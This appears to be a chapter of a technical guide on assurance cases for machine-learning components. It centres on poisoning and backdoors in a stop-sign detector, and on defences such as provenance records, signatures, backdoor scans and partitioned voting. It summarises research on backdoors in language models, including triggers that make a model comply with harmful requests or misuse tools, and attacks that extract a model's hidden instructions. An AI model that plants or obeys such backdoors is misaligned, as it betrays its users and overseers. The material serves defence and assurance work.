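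| Goal | Main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources:** the team knows who supplied every image, label and starting weight, and has stated reasons to trust them | Provenance records and audits | ◇ The origin of the truck's training data |
| **Later alterations:** the team would detect any change to the files after their supplier released them | Signatures | Nothing, if suppliers sign promptly and protect their keys |
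| **Remaining poison:** at most *c* poisoned images remain in the training data | Inspection and filtering | ◇ Poisoned images that neither people nor filters recognise |
| **Tolerance:** with up to *c* poisoned images, the detector still finds stop signs that carry the attacker's mark | Experiments with planted triggers, or a certified defence | ◇ Triggers that the team has not tried |
| **Search:** the team has looked for triggers in the finished detector and found none | Backdoor scans and sticker attacks | ◇ Triggers outside the range of the search |

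The goal about how much poison remains and the goal about how much the detector tolerates must use the same number of poisoned images, *c*. If inspectors can only rule out 50 or more, and the detector tolerates up to 20, the argument doesn't cover 21 to 49. Because *c* counts only images, for the weights the author has to rely on the source, the signature and the search.

A *provenance record* lists who collected each image, when and with what equipment, who labelled it, and who has changed it since. AMLAS requires a data generation log, but this mainly explains the team's decisions, so the author would have to add names and access rights. A team that finds one poisoned image can use the record to trace everything else the same person handled. A dishonest supplier can keep perfect records of poisoned images, so trust in a supplier needs other evidence, such as an audit or a second source.

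A supplier can make later alterations detectable by calculating a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and signing the list of fingerprints with a private key. Changing one pixel changes the fingerprint, and nobody without the key can sign a new list. This would help with image sets that consist of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures, because an attacker can replace a picture after the compilers have listed it. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01% of one such set, LAION-400M, costs about $60. Users could detect these roughly 40,000 replacements by comparing the fingerprints of their downloads with those of the original pictures.

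A signature cannot reveal poison that was already in the file when the supplier signed it. If the truck's developers sign their weights, the car's team can confirm that it has the right file. But the developers may have unknowingly trained the network on poisoned images.

*Filtering* means removing suspicious images before the final training. In activation clustering, the team trains a model on the suspect data and groups the images in each class by the model's internal responses. Stop signs labelled "give way" may form their own small group. *SAGE* (2026) proposes starting from verified examples and using similarity to clean the rest of the data. A team can measure how well a filter works by planting poisoned images and counting how many it removes. The result applies to poison like the planted images, and an attacker who knows the filter can design images to get past it. Koh, Steinhardt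 and Liang got past several filters this way in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

A *backdoor scan* examines the trained model instead of the data. Neural Cleanse, an early scanner, finds the smallest pattern for each class that makes the model assign images of other classes to it. If the give-way class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, somebody may have planted a trigger for it. The scan doesn't require the model's training data, so it is useful for a detector built on the truck's weights.

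A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence, because the trigger may not be the kind of pattern the tool looks for. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the trigger was any file path containing the company's name, and it worked with paths that were not in the poisoned text. On a road sign, the equivalent might be any sticker that a council uses to number its signs.

Searching for the worst sticker, as the evasion argument does, also means searching for triggers. A small yellow square covers less than 10% of a sign, so a proof of the evasion claim would also rule it out as a trigger. But the testers have only attack results, not a proof, and an attack that improves a sticker step by step may miss a trigger that has no effect until it is almost complete.

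### Why a percentage is the wrong unit

Researchers have usually measured poison as a share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) suggests that for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples matters more. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text.

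Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

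Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The study has limits. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and designed to trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

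*SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, trying to make it use software tools in hidden ways. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to every behaviour.

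To study whether poisoning survives, Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. In the most successful version of the attack, the final success rate over 32 attempts was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. They did not test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would still work with more clean text.

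The percentage of training data that is poisoned can still be useful to know when the poison makes a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the share of poison *ε* increased. The damage was roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They did not measure backdoors.

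In the stop-sign case, a claim that at most 0.1% of the 50,000 training images are poisoned allows 50 poisoned images. If the team expands the set to 5 million, the same claim allows 5,000. An author should therefore state *c* as a number of images and reconsider it whenever the data changes. The threat model's 1% should also be stated as a number, which is 500 images for the original set.

None of these experiments involved road signs, so the team has to find out how many poisoned images its own detector tolerates. It could plant triggers in 5, 10, 20 and 50 images, each in a separate copy of the training set, and see how many it takes for the backdoor to work. If 20 images are enough, the detector tolerates fewer than 20. A failed attempt with 20 would not show that the detector tolerates that many, because a cleverer trigger might still work.

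### A certified limit on tolerance

A certified defence can guarantee that a model tolerates a certain number of changes to its training data, whatever the trigger. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate groups, trains a classifier on each group, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a group based on its own content, so adding or removing one image affects only one group and can change at most one vote.

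Suppose there are 250 classifiers. For one picture of a sign, 150 vote for "stop", 60 for "give way" and the other 40 for various other signs. Each poisoned group can take one vote from "stop" and add one to "give way", which reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 44 changes the vote is 106 to 104, so "stop" still wins. After 45 it is 105 to 105. Levine and Feizi number the classes and settle a tie in favour of the lower number. The number of changes that the vote tolerates is

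⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *τ*)/2⌋,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the two leading classes, *τ* is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding down. The result is 45 if "stop" has the lower number and 44 otherwise.

The guarantee works in both directions, so if the team's data differs from the clean data by no more than 44 insertions and removals, classifiers trained on the clean data would also have answered "stop". This holds even if the picture contains a trigger, but the answer may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the protection against backdoors assumes the trigger would fail if nobody had poisoned the data. A sticker that fools cleanly trained classifiers is an evasion attack, which this defence does not address.

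Altering an image counts as two changes, removing the original and inserting a new version, so the vote of 150 to 60 tolerates only 22 altered images, not the 50 in the example. Inspection could help show that no more than 22 remain. If 23 or more did, a random sample of about 6,100 images would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Voting could not practically tolerate the threat model's 500 altered images, which count as 1,000 changes. The team would need at least 2,000 classifiers in complete agreement, each trained on about 25 images.

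Smaller groups also make each classifier less accurate, as Levine and Feizi found when they tested the method on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (images of German traffic signs).

| Data | Number of classifiers | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated by at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
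| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

In both cases, adding classifiers reduced accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because the individual classifiers became too inaccurate to agree. A lead of 90 votes among 250 would be hard to achieve on realistic images.

The method works much better if the team trusts the images and needs to guard only against false labels. Levine and Feizi let all the classifiers share features learned from all the unlabelled images, and divide only the labels among the classifiers. With 400 classifiers on the traffic signs, this version was 95.8% accurate, and its predictions for at least half of the test images could withstand 176 false labels. It would suit a team that collected its own photographs and hired a contractor to label them. But if an attacker has altered the images, the shared features may be poisoned and the guarantee no longer holds.

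One later version of the basic method, *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023), adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes, which raises the share of images with a correct and certified answer by up to 3 or 4 percentage points. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, dividing the data in this way is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Large improvements would then have to come mainly from models that learn well from fewer examples.

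Levine and Feizi, and Rezaei and colleagues, tested only classifiers, which give one label per image. A detector produces a list of boxes, and the lists from 250 detectors would not match exactly. The team could instead have each detector answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the frame contains a stop sign, and count the answers. The guarantee would still hold, because it requires only that each answer depend on the frame and on one group of training images. However, the guarantee would not cover the sign's position, which SR3 requires the detector to find to within 1.2 metres.

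The practical obstacles are greater. Dividing 50,000 images among 250 detectors leaves each with 200, of which about four show stop signs. Those four cannot represent 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage. The car would also have to run all 250 detectors on every frame, 30 times a second.

Starting every detector from the truck's weights might make up for the lack of images, but it would remove the guarantee against an attacker who can tamper with those weights. A backdoor in them would be present in all 250 detectors before training began, so one sticker could change every vote.

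## Reviewing the argument and reopening it when attacks change

The author has marked the goals that are still open in the evasion and poisoning arguments, but a reviewer can't count on every author to do this. An *undeveloped premise* is one that the argument needs but does not support, whether or not the diagram marks it.

### Five places to look

A reviewer can work through the case in this order, starting with the gaps that are easiest to see:

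1. Look under each hollow diamond. In the evasion argument, there is one under the goal that no permitted pattern of stickers or paint reduces the detector's probability of success below *t*. The reviewer should ask who will supply the missing support, and whether anyone has already approved the car as though it existed.
2. Read each assumption and find out who supports it. In the original AMLAS pattern, A1.1 is the assumption that the system safety process has identified the requirements on the detector. If the safety engineers considered only accidents, their list contains nothing about altered signs.
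3. Open each document that a context node refers to, and ask what it leaves out. C2.5 holds the robustness requirements. If the author fills it with the original table of weather, light, obscuration and damage, G2.5 becomes a claim about natural conditions. It could be true even if a few well-placed stickers hide any stop sign.
4. Check that each justification gives a reason. In J5.1, the author justifies the approach to verification. "Testing is an appropriate way to verify an object detector" fills the placeholder, but it would fit any other detector equally well and doesn't explain why these tests are enough for this requirement.
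5. Look for premises that have no node. The AMLAS data pattern has none for the premise that nobody tampered with the training images.

Most of the difficulty of an assurance case can lie in an assumption. Odu and colleagues' collection includes a pattern for protecting a drone's collision-avoidance system against security threats. It requires a claim about each identified threat and assumes that "All relevant threats have been identified".

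A premise with no node in the diagram is the hardest to find because reviewers have to identify it from their own knowledge, whereas software could list every diamond, assumption, context and justification. Reviewers can look for a missing premise by taking each group of supporting claims and trying to describe a situation in which they are all true but the claim above them is false. For the training data, that could be a relevant, complete, accurate and balanced set in which 50 images train the detector to misread stop signs that have a yellow square on them.

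A reviewer who has never heard of poisoning probably won't think of this, so the review needs a security specialist, or at least an outside list of attacks such as the NIST taxonomy. The one clue in AMLAS is the rationale that Paterson and colleagues require for covering these four data properties, where a reviewer can ask why protection from tampering isn't a fifth. Their diagram labels this rationale J2.2, a label they also use in stage 2, so the reviewer should also cite the stage.

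### Recording doubt

The author of an assurance case records reasons for trusting a link or a document at an assurance claim point, and can record reasons for doubt in defeaters. *Eliminative argumentation* builds confidence by removing such doubts one at a time. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes *undermining* defeaters, which are reasons why evidence might be unreliable, as well as rebutting ones. In eliminative argumentation, an *undercutting* defeater is a flaw in an inference, so the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true.

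An author can mark an inference "Is OK" and stop there only if the premise is logically equivalent to the conclusion. No inference from failed attacks to robustness meets that standard.

Defeaters are also central to Assurance 2.0, a more rigorous way of building assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, aim for *indefeasible* confidence, meaning roughly that no realistic new information would change the conclusion. The case is incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater with evidence or accepted it as a *residual doubt*, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains. Indefeasible confidence is a demanding standard for claims about attackers, given how often new attacks have broken published defences.

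GSN has a dialectic extension for the same purpose. A reviewer can add a goal or evidence that challenges another part of the argument and mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. People usually draw defeaters in the notation of eliminative argumentation, according to *CoDefeater* (2024), but they have also added them to GSN and CAE.

A vague defeater such as "the tests may be inadequate" is of little use, because nobody can tell when they have answered it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the rationale for each defeater, the assumption underlying it and its severity. Here are two for the stop-sign detector, with some further fields:

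| | Untested adaptive attack | Unexamined data supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Defeater | The testers designed stickers to fool the detector in single frames. A pattern designed to beat the detector and the car's memory of signs together might hide the sign for the whole approach. | The company that supplied the images hired a subcontractor to label 5,000 of them. Someone there could have planted a backdoor. |
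| Target | The inference from "no tested pattern reduces success below *t*" to "no permitted pattern does" | The provenance records, which support the goal that the team knows and trusts its sources |
| Type | Undercutting | Undermining |
| Rationale | The memory defeats some older attacks, but nobody designed those attacks to beat it | The records name the supplier and omit the subcontractor |
| Underlying assumption | The attacker can find out how the memory works | One employee could change labels unnoticed |
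| Severity | High: the pattern would work on every car with the detector | High: so would the trigger |
| What would refute it | Two teams attack the detector and memory together, their attacks pass the usual checks, and neither finds a pattern that reduces success below *t* | Other people relabel all 5,000 images without seeing the original labels, and find no false ones |
| Residual doubt | Attacks that neither team thought of | Altered images with correct labels |

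If either team finds a pattern that works, the first defeater succeeds and the evasion claim fails.

At a minute per image, relabelling all 5,000 of the subcontractor's images would take about 83 hours, so relabelling a sample would be quicker. If ten of the images are poisoned, a sample of about 1,300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling from the whole data set would require ten times as many images for the same chance. The team could remove the remaining doubt by discarding the subcontractor's images and retraining the detector from its original starting weights, but it would then have to repeat its tests.

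Some researchers express the remaining doubt as a number. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) knew of little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with a controlled experiment or a historical study.

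BlackBerry QNX, a software company, illustrates the danger of false precision with an example in which rough inputs such as "about 60%" produce a confidence of 78.73662772635%. The company also points out that without numbers, nobody can calculate which inputs matter most. For the evasion claim, any such calculation would require guessing about attacks that nobody has tried.

### Whether patterns encourage box-filling

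Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. One of her main concerns is confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

A pattern could make confirmation bias worse, because its top claim is written before anyone has collected evidence. The 2025 AMLAS patterns have no placeholder for reasons a claim might be false, although Paterson and colleagues do want testers to look for difficult cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

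The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review and found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts.

Defenders have several replies. In one, Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed Leveson's paper, questions her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation, so comparing accident rates between industries can't show whether safety cases help. But this reply doesn't address confirmation bias.

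Another reply is that the fault lies in how people use safety cases. Haddon-Cave himself wanted them to be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". Supporters of Assurance 2.0 try to build this attitude into the method. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how they search for defeaters and write *counter-cases*, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. For the stop-sign detector, the top claim of a counter-case would be that an attacker within the threat model can hide a sign. Assurance 2.0 also has reusable templates, so developers can use patterns and look for doubts at the same time.

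Authors can fill in defeaters thoughtlessly too. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which presumably means weak objections that make a case look well tested once its author has dismissed them. For example, an author could raise and refute the objection that the labellers might have mistaken trees for stop signs. This is a good reason to have someone other than the author write the defeaters.

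*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias and a lack of guidance on constructing an effective argument among the published criticisms of assurance cases. A pattern provides some of that guidance, so it might improve a beginner's case even if it makes the beginner less critical.

Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that means. Much the same is true of argument patterns. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies, and they find independent applications such as SMIRK encouraging. SMIRK shows that a team can use the patterns, but it does not show that using them makes a car safer.

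### Filling in patterns with language models

Odu and colleagues tested whether language models could fill in patterns. They collected patterns and human-written cases for five systems, using one system as a worked example and the other four as tests. They translated each pattern into a list of statements, such as "Undeveloped (G4)", and gave it to GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo along with the name of a system.

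In eight set-ups, Odu and colleagues varied whether the prompt also included the worked example, facts about the system and an explanation of GSN. In a ninth, they gave the models only a request for an assurance case, with no pattern. They ran every set-up five times and measured how closely the results matched the human-written cases.

Without a pattern, the results were very poor, with a median cosine similarity of at most 0.23. The best set-up overall included the pattern, the worked example and facts about the system. GPT-4o, the better of the two models in most comparisons, achieved these median scores with it:

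| System | Character match | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| Underwater robot | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Infusion pump | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Messaging server | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

A score of 1 is a perfect match on the first three measures. BLEU compares words and short phrases, and Odu and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare meaning. Two of the researchers also rated how reasonable each case was, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). Odu and colleagues conclude that the models can produce first drafts but experts still have to correct them.

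Even a high similarity score is weak evidence that a case is sound. When GPT-4o received only the pattern and the name of the drone system, its character match was 0.82, slightly higher than with the facts and the example. Much of the score must therefore come from repeating the pattern's wording. The score also barely changes with some important differences in meaning. "No permitted pattern hides the sign" and "no tested pattern hides the sign" differ by one word, but the team has evidence only for the second claim.

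The comparison also assumes that the human-written case is right. A perfect copy of the drone case would include its assumption that all relevant threats had been identified. In the underwater robot case, the human-written version left two branches undeveloped, and GPT-4o filled them in, producing 42 elements where the original had 24. The additions could be useful if they were true, but a similarity score can't show whether they are. If they were false, the model would have replaced an acknowledged gap with made-up support.

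Odu and colleagues acknowledge that the original cases may also have been in the models' training data. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the scores would still not measure whether the claims were true.

Odu extended the work to AMLAS in a master's thesis completed in December 2024. The thesis includes a safety case for the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts the paths of other road users. The case was written by hand and then generated with a language model. It uses only the AMLAS patterns for scoping, requirements and deployment, so the test did not cover the patterns for data, learning and verification, where an author would have to deal with most of the evidence about poisoning and evasion.

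Language models may be more useful for reviewing assurance cases than for drafting them. *CoDefeater* examines in two case studies whether the models can suggest defeaters. A reviewer can easily discard a bad suggestion, but a plausible false claim in a draft may survive into the finished case.

### What should reopen a closed claim

A team can close a claim once it has enough evidence and has dealt with the known defeaters. Later events can remove that support without anyone changing the diagram.

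| Event | Example | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | Someone publishes a sticker pattern that the testers' search missed | The goals about the strongest attack and about stickers and paint |
| New data source | The team buys images from another company | The data argument (G3.1), the goals about sources and remaining poison, and the separation of suppliers under G5.2 |
| Retraining | The team adds pictures of stickers and trains the detector again | Every result measured on the old model, including tests in fog, attacks, searches for triggers and tests on the car |
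| Changed environment | The maker starts selling the car in another country | The description of the environment, the safety requirements, the relevance of the data and the threat model |

Until someone has checked a reopened claim, every claim above it, up to G1.1, is in doubt as well.

In AMLAS, this work belongs under G6.4, the claim that a process will deal with violated deployment assumptions throughout the component's life. The published pattern gives this goal a context node but no evidence. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring that could support it. *Online* monitoring checks the component's performance during use, and the system can switch to another component or mode if performance is too poor. *Offline* monitoring looks for wider changes that could make the safety requirements unsuitable.

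Online monitoring may miss a hidden stop sign for the same reason a safety monitor may. Unless the car can check a map, the maker will probably learn of the attack from a researcher, a driver or an accident. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for following security research and reports from the road, and to have the authority to reopen the assurance case.

That person can use the assumptions recorded with each defeater to decide what to watch for. Suppose the team refutes the defeater about the car's memory by showing that the memory makes the best attack fail. If a software update later shortens the memory, the team should reopen the defeater, even though the detector hasn't changed. When several doubts arise at once, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends dealing with the most significant first. The team should deal with a published pattern that already works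 on cars in service before a question about a supplier whose images the team hasn't yet used.

### Linking attacks to the claims they affect

In a large case, finding every claim that a new attack affects could take a long time. *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) proposes tracking the connections between attacks and claims for language models with an *ontology*, a machine-readable description of concepts and the relations between them.

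Their ontology links a network of attacks and defences to a network containing the claims and evidence of a GSN argument, with attacks added as counterclaims. Each link is a statement with a subject, a relation and an object. For the stop-sign detector, two statements might be "sticker attack A defeats test method B" and "test method B supports the goal about stickers and paint". When an engineer adds attack A, a query can follow the links from it to the goal.

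In the first of two examples from Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues, an attacker uses unusual combinations of characters to make a model swear or reveal its hidden instructions. The ontology records the type of attack, the model, the characters and the attack's success rate. An engineer could use this information to set up a simple filter straight away, adjust it after experiments and eventually retrain the model.

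The second, a self-described toy example, concerns a model that translates a short program from C++ to Python. The argument has separate claims about three defences: a filter for prompts unlike the model's training data, a check for injected commands in the translated code, and a check for code that fails to validate users' input. A counterclaim is that people might give the finished program wrong or manipulated input. The proposed answer is to add checks on the input and warn the user.

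These examples show that attacks, defences and an assurance argument can share one machine-readable structure. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues describe the work as research in progress, and they did not test it on a real product. They report no test of whether a query finds every claim affected by a new attack, and no measurement of whether the method saves time or makes a model more robust. People also have to write the arguments and the ontology by hand, which the researchers plan to address.

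A query can only follow links that somebody has recorded. Suppose someone shows that a projector across the road can hide a stop sign from a detector by shining a pattern onto the sign. The detector's threat model covers only paint, scratches and stickers, so if an engineer files the projector under a new type of attack, a query may find no claims linked to it. Someone would still have to notice that the threat model is out of date.
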